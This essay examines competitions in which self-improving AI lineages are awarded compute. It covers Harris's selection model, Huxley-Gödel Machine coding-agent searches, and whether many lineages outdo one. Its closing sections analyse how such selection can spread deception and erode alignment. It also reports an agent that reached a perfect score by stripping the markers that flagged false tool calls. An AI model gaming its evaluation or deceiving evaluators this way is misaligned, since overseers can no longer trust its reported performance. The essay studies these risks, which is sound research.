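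The takeover criterion generalises this example. If we divide all the programs into two groups, S and T, and S has the higher exponent, then S's share of the compute approaches 100%. This is because T's total eventually stays below aᵗ and S's stays above bᵗ, for some a smaller than b, so T's share is at most 1 ÷ (1 + (b/a)ᵗ), which approaches zero.

Some groups have no single exponent, because their growth alternates between good and bad spells that get longer and longer. S is then sure to take over only if its lowest long-run growth rate exceeds T's highest. Otherwise T may keep making comebacks. Equal exponents also don't guarantee that both groups survive. A lineage with a fitness of t/(t+1) in generation t has an exponent of 1, but it dies out next to one whose fitness is always 1.

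Harris also proves that a descendant's exponent is never higher than its ancestor's, so each generation can only preserve the ancestor's potential or lose some of it. In one of his examples, every program has two possible successors, one slightly fitter than itself and one slightly less fit, and the size of the change halves each generation. A line that starts at a fitness of 1 and improves every generation approaches 2. A line whose first step is downwards can never get above 1, however good its later steps are, and its share of the compute eventually disappears.

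### Why fitness can fall, and how locked copies help

The model so far does not ensure that fitness rises. For example, a program might always design the same, slightly worse successor, which designs a worse one in turn. There is never more than one program to choose from, so the selection term in Price's equation is zero. The redesign term is negative every time, so fitness can fall to zero.

An intelligent system could design something worse than itself, because a design can fail in ways its designer didn't foresee. A temporary decline may also be a necessary step towards a better design.

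One remedy is to require that every program has at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. The long-run geometric average of fitness is then at least η times the highest fitness of any reachable program. This minimum can be very low, such as 0.2 when η is 10% and the highest fitness is 2. Average fitness may also fluctuate forever.

Locked copies give a much stronger guarantee. Each program must give an unchanged copy of itself at least a fraction η of the compute it hands down, and that copy produces only further copies with the same fitness. If reachable fitness has an upper limit, average fitness then converges to that limit, and almost all the compute ends up with programs whose fitness is close to it.

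The proof uses a threshold just below the maximum fitness. Some program above the threshold eventually appears, and its locked copies then multiply by more than the threshold in every generation. All other programs multiply more slowly, either because their fitness is below the threshold or because they keep losing a fraction η of their offspring to the locked group. By the takeover criterion, the locked group therefore takes over the population.

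In a real programme, a laboratory might reserve 5% of each model's compute for an unchanged copy that stays in the competition. Bad redesigns would then waste time and compute but couldn't destroy the lineage's earlier progress.

However, the theorem puts no limit on how long this could take. Suppose a line that grows by a factor of 1.3 per generation starts with a millionth of the compute held by a rival that grows by a factor of 1.2. It needs about 173 generations to catch up, or more than 14 years at one generation a month. The mathematical model can also assign a program any fraction of the compute, however tiny. A real laboratory has to run whole AI models, so a successor with a one-in-a-million chance of being proposed will probably never appear.

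Under the same conditions, the locked copies take over, and the share of compute held by programs that still design anything new approaches zero. The competition would produce very fit programs, and then nearly all the compute would go to copying them. A laboratory that wanted research to continue at scale would have to set aside compute for new designs.

### When fitness has no upper limit

If fitness has no limit, locked copies no longer eliminate the weak programs. Average fitness still reaches arbitrarily high values from time to time, but a large part of the population can have zero fitness.

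Harris constructs a case in which each new program on the main line is so much fitter than its predecessors that its offspring make up nearly all of the next generation. If 10% of its offspring's compute goes to a locked copy, 1% to the next program on the main line, and 89% to failures, then close to 89% of that generation consists of failures, even though average fitness is higher than ever. Locked copies of earlier programs don't prevent this because their share of the population is now negligible. Harris leaves open whether average fitness can also keep falling back to low levels.

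This case resembles an intelligence explosion, in which each generation far surpasses the last. It can arise even with a fixed number of chips, because a growth factor only measures a lineage's claim on compute relative to other lineages' claims. People set the fitness function, so they could cap growth, for instance by letting no lineage more than double its claim in a round. But two lineages that both reach the cap grow equally fast, so the fitness function no longer favours the better one.

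Even when fitness converges, it measures only how much compute a model receives. The competition produces better self-improvers if people award compute for self-improvement. Harris shows that selection increases deception along with capability if deceiving evaluators also gets a model more compute.

### What the model leaves out

Harris calls the model extremely simplified. The programs don't communicate, and their lineages don't act strategically towards one another or form coalitions. No program changes how it designs successors in response to what other programs or people do. Lineages also can't recombine, which rules out merging two codebases or reusing part of an earlier system.

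The last omission matters most for the reader's proposal, in which lines of models recombine. If P could copy what makes Q's later successors good, P's prospects could improve after the first round, which the theorem about exponents rules out. Dropping Q would also do less harm once P had learned from it. Real systems such as AdaEvolve already share in this way.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

A lineage exponent describes the distant future, so a laboratory can't measure it directly. The laboratory can instead look at the descendants a model has had so far. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judging an agent by its descendants works better than judging it by its own score. "Huxley" refers to the biologist Julian Huxley and his concept of a clade, an ancestor and all its descendants.

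The team worked with coding agents that rewrite their own software, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. For each agent, they defined "clade-metaproductivity" as the expected performance of the best agent in its clade when the search ends. This differs from Harris's exponent, which concerns the growth of the whole line over unlimited time, but both judge an ancestor by its descendants. The search estimates it with a simple ratio:

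clade estimate = tests passed by the whole clade ÷ tests taken by the whole clade

Suppose an agent passes 4 of 10 tests, and its two children pass 7 of 10 and 16 of 20. Its clade has passed 27 of 40, or 67.5%. Another agent passes 6 of 10, but its children pass 4 of 10 and 5 of 20, so its clade has passed 15 of 40, or 37.5%. A search guided by the agents' own scores would favour the second agent, while one guided by clade scores would favour the first.

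At each step, the Huxley-Gödel Machine either has an agent write a modified copy of itself or gives one agent one more test. It adds a new agent whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. That allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800. To choose a parent, it draws a random number for each agent from a distribution based on its clade's passes and failures, then picks the agent with the highest number. Clades with few results have wide distributions, so their agents can still be chosen. The distributions narrow as the budget runs out. The search chooses which agent to test in the same way, but uses each agent's own passes and failures instead of its clade's.

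This flexibility saves compute. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests agents in fixed batches, so an agent that fails nine tasks in a row can keep using up tests that could have gone to a more promising one.

Wang and colleagues then checked how well each measure predicted the best score among an agent's descendants. An agent's own benchmark score correlated with that best score at only 0.27 to 0.44, depending on the benchmark and search method. The clade estimate correlated with it at 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the SWE-bench software problems, and at 0.63 on Polyglot. To avoid predicting a result from itself, the team left out the agent's own tests and the branch containing its best descendant.

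The low correlations show that cases like P and Q arise in practice. Even a correlation of 0.44 means that the agents' own scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in their descendants' best results. However, the team calculated each method's correlation on the tree that method had grown, so the figures don't compare the measures on the same population. The clade estimate also uses more information, but a new agent has no descendants, so its clade estimate is just its own score. The measure could therefore favor Q only if Q survived long enough to have descendants.

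In the main comparison, each method had a budget of 800 tests and started from the same agent. The third method, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, always modifies the best agent found so far.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 50.0% | stopped by errors | 25.4% | 572 |
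| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 58% fewer CPU-hours than the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench and 85% fewer on Polyglot. Its lead in accuracy is much less certain. It solved 34 of 60 tasks (56.7%) and the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 32 (53.3%), a gap that chance could easily produce. Some of the time saved comes from running modifications and tests in parallel, which a search guided by the agents' own scores could also do.

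A larger run used 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems. It raised the score of an agent that used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, from 53.2% to 61.4%. The improved agent also scored 40.1% on problems from a related benchmark that weren't used in the search, compared with 34.8% for the original agent. With the full GPT-5 model, it matched the best human-designed agent on that benchmark's leaderboard as of September 2025. The run changed only the software and prompts around the models, not their weights.

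### Later tests of the method

Other groups have since rerun the search as a baseline for their own methods, generally with newer models. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, ran it with Qwen3.6-35B, a Chinese open-weight model, and a budget of 200 tests. The score rose from 68.3% to 73.3% on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, a gain of three tasks, and from 50.8% to 77.9% on a similar set from Polyglot. The agent evolved on Polyglot then scored 13.3% on the harder SWE-bench Pro, below its ancestor's 16.7%. An agent evolved on SWE-bench Verified worked well with a different model, raising DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on that benchmark from 45% to 70%.

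The Mendel version adds borrowing between lineages, which Harris's model excludes. When one agent fails a task that an agent from another lineage has also tried, it can study the other's attempt and adapt what worked. An agent can also compare its own attempts at different tasks. With the same number of tests and modifications, the Mendel version scored 78.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 93.2% on Polyglot. Without the comparisons across lineages, it scored only 74.6% on Polyglot, slightly below the Huxley search. This suggests that recombination matters a great deal, though Liu and colleagues could do only a few repeated runs.

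*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) applied the Huxley search to GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark. With the model set to low reasoning effort, the search raised the pass rate on unseen tasks from 68.8% to 75.0%, then stopped finding better agents. The paper's own method, which also evolves an AI code reviewer to help guide the search, reached 82.1%. So self-modification can still improve agents built on a much stronger model than those in the original experiments.

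In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026) criticise the Huxley search for testing agents on randomly chosen tasks, because an agent that happens to get easy ones looks better than it is. Wang and colleagues had noticed a related problem. Easy tasks finish sooner, so when tests run in parallel, the early results are too favourable. Many agents passed their first ten tests and then did much worse, and the bias remained noticeable until about 50 tests.

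Fu and colleagues test every agent on the same tasks and also have a language model read the code of two agents and pick the one it expects to do better, without seeing any test results. On Polyglot, their method reached 31.1% in 224 CPU-hours, compared with the 30.5% in 347 hours that the Huxley team reported. In one search, the language model identified a lineage like Q before it had any descendants. It gave its highest rating to an agent that several others outscored, and that agent's child became the best of the whole search.

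Their experiment on TerminalBench, a set of long tasks that agents carry out through a command line, shows that search scores can be misleading. The agent with the highest search score solved 19 of 50 tasks during the search, but in three fresh runs on the full benchmark it averaged 28.1%, slightly below the starting agent's 29.2%. The agent the judge preferred solved 18 of 50 during the search and averaged 36.7% in the fresh runs. Its main addition worked, while the top scorer's was switched off by default. This was a single search, but a laboratory that gave its compute to the top scorer would have gained nothing from the search.

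These studies mostly compare the final agents' scores, so the evidence that an agent's own score is a poor predictor of how well its descendants perform still comes mainly from Wang and colleagues' original runs.

### Do the improvers themselves get better?

Agents' scores can rise without the agents getting better at improving themselves, because a designer of constant skill can raise a score from 20% to 50% by making one useful change after another. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a more direct check, the swap test. Researchers give an early designer and a later one the same starting system and budget, and have each build successors. They then compare the successors on tasks that weren't used in the search. If the later designer's successors are better, the designer has improved.

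Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claim to have produced a better improver, 23 make some relevant comparison, but only four compare earlier and later improvers from the same starting point with equal budgets. Only 22% of the 90 studies evaluate two or more complete reruns, so many of the reported gains could come from a lucky run.

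The usual alternative is to repeat the whole search with the original designer making every change, as the Darwin Gödel Machine paper did. This tests whether letting the designer change helps overall, but it doesn't isolate the later designer's skill, because by then the two searches are working on different agents.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to a swap test when they compared the original and evolved hyperagents as designers for a new task. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving old and new improvers the same starting information and reporting their gains relative to the tests, tokens and computing time they use. A lineage that designs better successors only because it uses more of these resources would then have no advantage.

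To show that self-improvement compounds, researchers would have to repeat the swap test over several generations and find that each designer's advantage over its predecessor was larger than the previous one. Cost is becoming less of an obstacle. The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run cost about $275 per modification, so a swap test with 50 attempts for each of two designers would have cost around $27,500. Fu and colleagues' searches on Polyglot, a different benchmark, cost at most about $5 per modification, or $500 for the same number.

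## Would many competing lineages outdo one well-funded line?

In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, the reader who proposed the competition expected a population of models to outdo a single line, because any one line may reach a limit. The reader argued that a varied population will probably include some lines with higher limits than others. Recombination then spreads each line's improvements, so the best models keep getting better even after most lines have stalled. Such a system "may grow faster and saturate later" than one model that keeps rebuilding itself.

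Harris's theorem on lineage exponents gives some support to the idea that many competing lineages would outdo one well-funded line. A single line can't recover potential it loses through a bad redesign, but a population may contain another line that avoided the mistake.

### What a population gains and what it costs

If ten lineages split a fixed budget equally, each gets a tenth of the compute. Whether the split is worthwhile depends on how much the lineages' performance ceilings differ and how much a model gains from extra compute.

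Suppose the ceilings of different lines follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 points and a standard deviation of 10. One line reaches 100 on average, while the best of ten independent lines averages about 115. Now subtract a penalty for each tenfold cut in a line's compute:

| Lineages | Gain from keeping the best | Net gain if a tenfold cut costs 10 points | Net gain if it costs 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
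| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 4.6 | −2.3 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 5.4 | −4.6 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 5.7 | −7.3 |
| 100 | 25.1 | 5.1 | −14.9 |

A population of lineages does better than a single line under the smaller penalty, though going from 5 lineages to 100 adds almost nothing. Under the larger penalty, each extra lineage makes the result worse.

The example overstates the advantage of many lineages because it treats them as independent. Real lines share ancestors, data and published methods, and trailing developers often imitate or distil the leading models. If three quarters of the variance in ceilings were common to all the lines, ten lineages would gain 7.7 points, rather than 15.4, from keeping the best. On the other hand, the example divides the compute equally until the end, and a laboratory could save much of that compute by closing weak lines early.

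### Evidence from cheap searches

Researchers have tested this trade-off in systems where language models evolve programs on separate islands. *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026) compares ten altered versions of one such system. The version that merged all the islands into one pool lost the most performance, because its search settled too early on a few dominant kinds of program. But recombination helped in *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026), where results improved steadily as the chance of selecting across islands rose from zero to one half, the highest value tested.

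However, using too many islands worsens results. *FunFuzz* (2026) describes a system that evolves inputs for testing software. In 24-hour runs, it did best with five islands, while using 10 or 20 gave each island too few rounds of improvement. *LLEMA* (2025) reports a similar result from a search for new materials. With 250 iterations to divide, five islands generally did better than one or 10.

No single number of separate starts is best in every case. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three search strategies on five tasks, varying the number of separate starts and the number of iterations for each. The best split changed with the strategy, the task and the total budget. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with one start was the best with forty.

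A laboratory could also skip evolution, have a model write many independent programs, and keep the best. Comparisons usually give both methods the same number of candidate programs. The same team replayed 600 runs for *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) and found that this convention had let the model process about six times as much text during evolution. When the amount of text was equal and programs that exploited faults in the scoring were excluded, evolution's lead was 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method. It stayed at 23% to 28% in the other three, all on one task. On most of these tasks, then, building on earlier programs added little beyond the benefit of making many attempts.

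*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) also found little difference between simple and complex searches for better mathematical bounds. The range of programs a search could consider mattered far more.

Spending more on each candidate may work better than producing more candidates. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) compares Vesper, which uses coding agents to develop each program, with the open-source OpenEvolve. OpenEvolve stopped improving even when its budget rose to $392, while Vesper came close to the best human result for $42. In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) put a persistent agent in charge of each of three islands and let it run its own experiments before submitting a program. Agents that could experiment found better programs than otherwise identical agents that couldn't. Both results favour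 a few lines with enough compute to work carefully.

### Why large models favour concentration

Changing an agent's prompt or code takes little compute, but a new frontier model needs an enormous training run. If the best model takes ten times as much compute to train as the tenth best, dividing that compute among ten lineages would produce ten models roughly as good as the tenth best. One of them might have a design that would win at full scale, but no lineage would have enough compute to find out. The world also has far too little compute to try more than a tiny fraction of the possible designs at that scale.

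Biological evolution produced human intelligence from a varied population, but very wastefully. If a brain makes two learning updates a second, it makes more than 1.2 billion in 20 years. These are lost when the person dies, and natural selection leaves only a slight change in gene frequencies. Humans partly escaped this limit through culture, which passes knowledge directly between generations.

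AI developers can avoid most of this waste. They can reuse code and data, and tune a training method on small models before training a large one. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. Given such methods, one large run is a much better use of a training budget than training millions of tiny variants.

Competition between lineages would come much closer to evolution's wastefulness if the lineages trained every new model from scratch instead of starting from its parent's weights.

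### Can research labour replace experiments?

A lineage with few chips might compensate by thinking harder, for example by choosing its experiments more carefully. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how well one input replaces another. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising firm raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra compute, as extra drivers are useless without extra taxis.

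Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two inputs in a standard formula:

research effort = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is compute for experiments, L is research labour, and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

The table below sets γ to one half. Its second column shows the effect of 100 times as much labour with the same experiments. The third shows a small lineage with a tenth of its rival's chips but AI ten times as efficient. This lineage has as much labour as its rival by Ord's formula, L = C × A, but can run only a tenth of the experiments.

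| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Small lineage's effort relative to its rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times | 46% |
| 1 | 10 times | 32% |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 18% |
| 0 | no increase | 10% |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to salaries, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek covering 2014 to 2024. Their first specification counts compute directly and gives σ = 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. The second counts experiments close to the size of the largest models, on the grounds that larger models require larger experiments, and gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so it implies that compute and labour are almost perfect complements.

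These opposite answers rest on little data. The laboratories don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every firm and year. This assumption holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, which is a particular problem for the second estimate. The first estimate falls to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices, which would make the inputs weak complements.

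If the first estimate is right, a lineage that lost chips could make up part of the loss with better ideas, and several lineages could remain in contention with unequal shares of compute. A lineage's progress might even accelerate indefinitely on a fixed number of chips, if its research ability grew faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

If the second is right, the competition would be much harsher. Better AI labour would soon be limited by the chips available for experiments, and if the supply of chips were fixed, a lineage could get more only if another got fewer. Progress could accelerate without more chips only if each improvement made the next one easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. An early lead in chips would be very hard to overcome.

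Their model also includes a term, λ, that supports the case for many lineages. It represents the loss from working in parallel, such as when researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.5, a line with ten times the research effort improves only about 3.2 times as fast. Ten small lineages would then lose less from splitting the budget than their shares suggest, unless they all tried the same things.

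Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, assumes a σ of exactly 1, with progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Ten times the labour with the same compute then yields about 3.5 times the progress. The evaluator METR had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that more productive researchers also gave the company a strong reason to buy more experiment compute, and puts AI's own share below 50%.

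Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. This is some evidence against strict complements. But if Anthropic was expanding its experiment compute at the same time, we can infer little from it about a lineage whose share of compute is fixed or falling.

### Do findings on small models carry over to large ones?

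A shortage of chips would hold back small lineages much less if small experiments could replace large ones. Whitfill and Wu use x for the factor by which an experiment can shrink and still be as informative. If a laboratory's research compute is a third of its training compute and ten lineages share it equally, each has enough for a thirtieth of one frontier-sized experiment. If x is 1,000, each has enough for about 33 experiments of a thousandth that size, all equally informative.

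The history of language models is not encouraging on this point. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tested past improvements on small models. Most individual changes, such as better optimisers, cut the compute needed by less than half, and the saving was about the same at every size tested. An exception was the transformer, the design behind most current language models, whose advantage over the older LSTM grew from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one.

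Gundlach and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. The exact percentage is uncertain because their own models had at most 29 million parameters.

A cheap competition between small models can eliminate a lineage that would do better at larger scale. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes multi-query attention, a 2019 technique that reduces a model's memory use. Researchers first tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, so its benefits weren't apparent. It became important once models grew.

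*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. A rival that cuts it by a factor of 1.5 at every scale would win a contest at the smaller scale and lose at the larger one.

Davidson nevertheless expects such effects to slow AI-driven progress only slightly. Companies probably measure their gains between successive models, and training compute doesn't grow much from one to the next. In another invented example, compute triples in a year, and holding it constant reduces the measured gain from about 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold. By the same logic, a laboratory could reduce the risk of dropping the wrong lineage by testing the leading ones at a somewhat larger scale each round.

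In response to an earlier version of this argument, Josephson says that the leading laboratories' "small" experiments can use dozens or hundreds of H100s. Each lineage would need at least that much compute to discover improvements that work mainly at scale.

Gundlach and colleagues' results also suggest that recombination may yield less than hoped. Multiplying the compute savings from the individual changes they tested gives 21.7-fold, but a model with all of the changes saved only 7.9-fold. If separate lineages had each found one of these changes, merging them would have given a little over a third of the multiplied figure.

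Small lineages might do better by competing on training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data cut the compute needed for a given performance 12-fold, while better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used only 10^19 operations, so it is an open question whether data matters as much at the frontier.

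### How much compute does a competitive model need?

The case for concentration is weaker if a frontier model needs less compute than people assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. He attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the later stages of training, though a commenter points out that the largest models may have used more.

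An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and large training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that. A training run of 10^26 operations would therefore take about 70 million GPU-hours, or ten days on a cluster of 300,000 H100s, equivalent to the Colossus 1 data centre. A laboratory with such a cluster could complete about nine of these runs in three months, enough for several lineages near the frontier.

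DeepSeek-V3 also shows that a poorer line can stay competitive. Josephson reports that its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, about an eleventh of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and ran on less powerful chips. However, DeepSeek's most important improvements work best at scale.

More efficient training also helps a concentrated effort, since a laboratory that gave all its chips to one line could use the same methods to train an even stronger model. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

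A compromise would be to pay for one large initial training run and let many lineages branch from it. Anthropic's data suggest that such branches can differ considerably in ability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The article attributes such gains to reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards successful behaviour. Because the branches would share a foundation, they'd probably share many weaknesses, and having many of them would offer less protection against all of them reaching the same limit.

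### Where many lineages make sense

Competing lineages work best for agent code, prompts and tools, because a laboratory can test each variant directly on the model it will run with. Each modification in Fu and colleagues' searches cost at most about $5. Even at $1 per GPU-hour, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, enough to pay for 14 million modifications at $5 each. For large training runs, one line or a handful makes more sense, unless the designs differ enough to justify the expense.

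Training methods fall in between. Many lineages can compete on small models, but the results only roughly predict performance at scale. The laboratory would therefore need to reserve enough compute to try several of the leaders on larger models before choosing one for a full run.

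## What would be selected besides capability?

An allocation rule selects for any trait that raises a lineage's share of the compute. Research skill does this, but skipping safety checks or cheating on the test can too. The people who run the competition may not want these shortcuts or even know about them.

The trait most at risk is alignment, the degree to which a model acts as its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. A population of models can lose alignment because maintaining it takes resources, because nobody measures it and successive redesigns gradually reduce it, or because misaligned behaviour earns a higher score. These problems can occur together but need different solutions. For example, safety methods that use fewer resources would not fix a test that rewards cheating.

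### When alignment costs resources

Suppose two lineages are equally capable and each starts with half the chips. One spends part of its compute checking its successors for dangerous behaviour, so its claim on the chips grows 5% more slowly each round. After n rounds,

careful lineage's share = 0.95ⁿ ÷ (1 + 0.95ⁿ)

This gives the lineage a share of about 26% after 20 rounds and 4% after 60, which would take five years at one round a month. This decline can happen without anyone deciding against safety. Its size depends heavily on how much more slowly the lineage grows. If the lineage grew only 1% more slowly, it would still have a 35% share after 60 rounds.

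The careful lineage gains no advantage from its safety work if both lineages benefit equally. Suppose customers trust the laboratory more because of that work, and the extra revenue pays for 10% more chips each round. Both lineages then get 10% more compute, so their shares are what they would have been without it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model of human and AI populations to show a related problem. Alignment can strengthen people's capacity to support AI systems, but it reduces the AI's immediate reproduction, so mutual benefit alone doesn't explain why selection would favour it. In that model, selection can still favour a mixture of aligned and self-directed behaviour if the mixture grows faster in the long run than either would alone.

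The usual reply is that safety work may also improve performance. A model that follows instructions reliably wastes fewer experiments, and a lineage that checks its successors may catch ordinary bugs as well as dangerous behaviour. If safety work lowers growth by 5% but its benefits raise growth by 8%, the combined factor is 0.95 × 1.08, or 1.026. The careful lineage then has about 63% of the compute after 20 rounds and 82% after 60. The benefits must raise growth by about 5.3% to offset the 5% loss.

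Researchers call the performance lost to safety training the "safety tax". Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define it for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering:

safety tax = reasoning score before safety training − score after, or zero if the score did not fall

They trained three small models derived from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to recognise and refuse harmful requests. Their method compares the direction in which safety training would move the model's weights with the direction that would improve its reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the safety update. The table gives average scores on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

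| Model size (parameters) | Before safety training | Five other safety methods | SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 43.5 to 46.0 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 60.0 to 63.5 | 64.8 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | 64.4 to 72.6 | 73.8 |

Most of the other methods lowered performance, while this one left it about the same. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the average safety score rose from 44 to 93. But the method also trains on reasoning problems, which could hide some of the performance lost to safety training. The tests in the table also don't measure needless refusals. Even with extra training to prevent them, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 22% of harmless prompts that looked suspicious, compared with 5% before safety training. The safer model would therefore do worse in a competition that scored models on such prompts.

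Refusing harmful requests is only a small part of alignment, so these results are little evidence of how much a lineage would lose by auditing every successor it builds. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, finds that studies of the tax measure different things and do not justify assuming that a loss is unavoidable. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes another method, adding synthetic documents to a model's initial training data, which has only a marginal effect on general capabilities. The paper argues that developers are more likely to adopt safety methods with a low tax. Competition for compute would strengthen that preference, and could favour a low-tax method over a more effective one.

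### When nobody measures alignment

If the tests don't measure alignment and alignment doesn't affect growth, the selection term in Price's equation is zero on average. Any change in average alignment then comes from redesign. Suppose each new generation keeps 99% of the average alignment of the one before. After 50 generations, the average is about 61% of its starting value, even though selection never acted against alignment.

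Some evidence suggests that redesigning models only for capability tends to reduce their alignment. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares 32 language models and finds that distillation and later stages of training can systematically weaken their resistance to harmful requests. A lineage could use either process to produce its successors. The paper recommends making safety an explicit objective or constraint in both.

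Chance also affects which traits spread, because only a few lineages may be competing. Suppose three lineages differ in alignment, and the most capable one wins nearly all the chips. Its level of alignment spreads with it, whether good or bad. Biologists call it hitchhiking when a trait becomes common because it happens to occur alongside a useful one. The luck would even out over many separate competitions, but a laboratory may run only one, and by the end it will have little variety left to select from.

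Fitness and usefulness to people may be only loosely related. Let μ(f) be the average usefulness of programs with fitness f, and let f* be the maximum fitness. Harris proves that if μ is continuous and bounded, the population's expected usefulness converges to μ(f*) under the conditions in which locked copies take over. If programs with maximum fitness tend to be slightly harmful, the population will become slightly harmful on average.

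The condition that μ is bounded excludes the worst cases. If a single bad program could do unlimited harm, expected usefulness could fall without limit even while almost all the compute went to the fittest programs, because a tiny share of the compute can be enough to run one dangerous system.

### When misaligned behaviour raises the score

Deception here means behaviour that raises a model's assessed worth without raising its real worth. It doesn't imply conscious intent. Harris models it by describing each program with two coordinates, c for its underlying capability and d for its deception strategy. Its fitness is the sum of what each contributes:

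f(c, d) = f_C(c) + f_D(d)

The model also assumes that capability and deception are independent. A program can have any amount of either, and a deceptive program is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor. Given these assumptions, locked copies, and an upper limit on fitness, the average contributions of capability and deception both rise to the highest levels the programs can reach.

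The proof can be pictured on a graph with capability's contribution to fitness on one axis and deception's on the other. The reachable combinations fit inside a rectangle, and total fitness is greatest at its top right corner, where both contributions are at their maximum. Average fitness converges to this highest value, so neither contribution can stay permanently below its own maximum.

In a numerical example, four types of program each start with a quarter of the compute and produce exact copies of themselves. Capability contributes 1.0 or 1.2 to a type's growth factor, and deception adds 0 or 0.3.

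| Type | Growth factor | Share after 10 rounds | Share after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, less capable | 1.0 | 1.3% | under 0.1% |
| Honest, more capable | 1.2 | 7.9% | 1.1% |
| Deceptive, less capable | 1.3 | 17.5% | 5.3% |
| Deceptive, more capable | 1.5 | 73.3% | 93.5% |

The more capable honest type loses to the less capable deceptive one because its multiplier is 1.2 and the deceptive type's is 1.3. Capability still spreads, and after ten rounds the more capable types hold 81% of the compute, while the deceptive types hold 91%. A laboratory that measured only capability would think the competition was going well because it would not detect the spread of deception.

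Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tasks instead of human judgement. This could remove the pressure to deceive human evaluators, but it wouldn't stop programs from exploiting flaws in an automatic test. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, for example, an agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect false tool calls.

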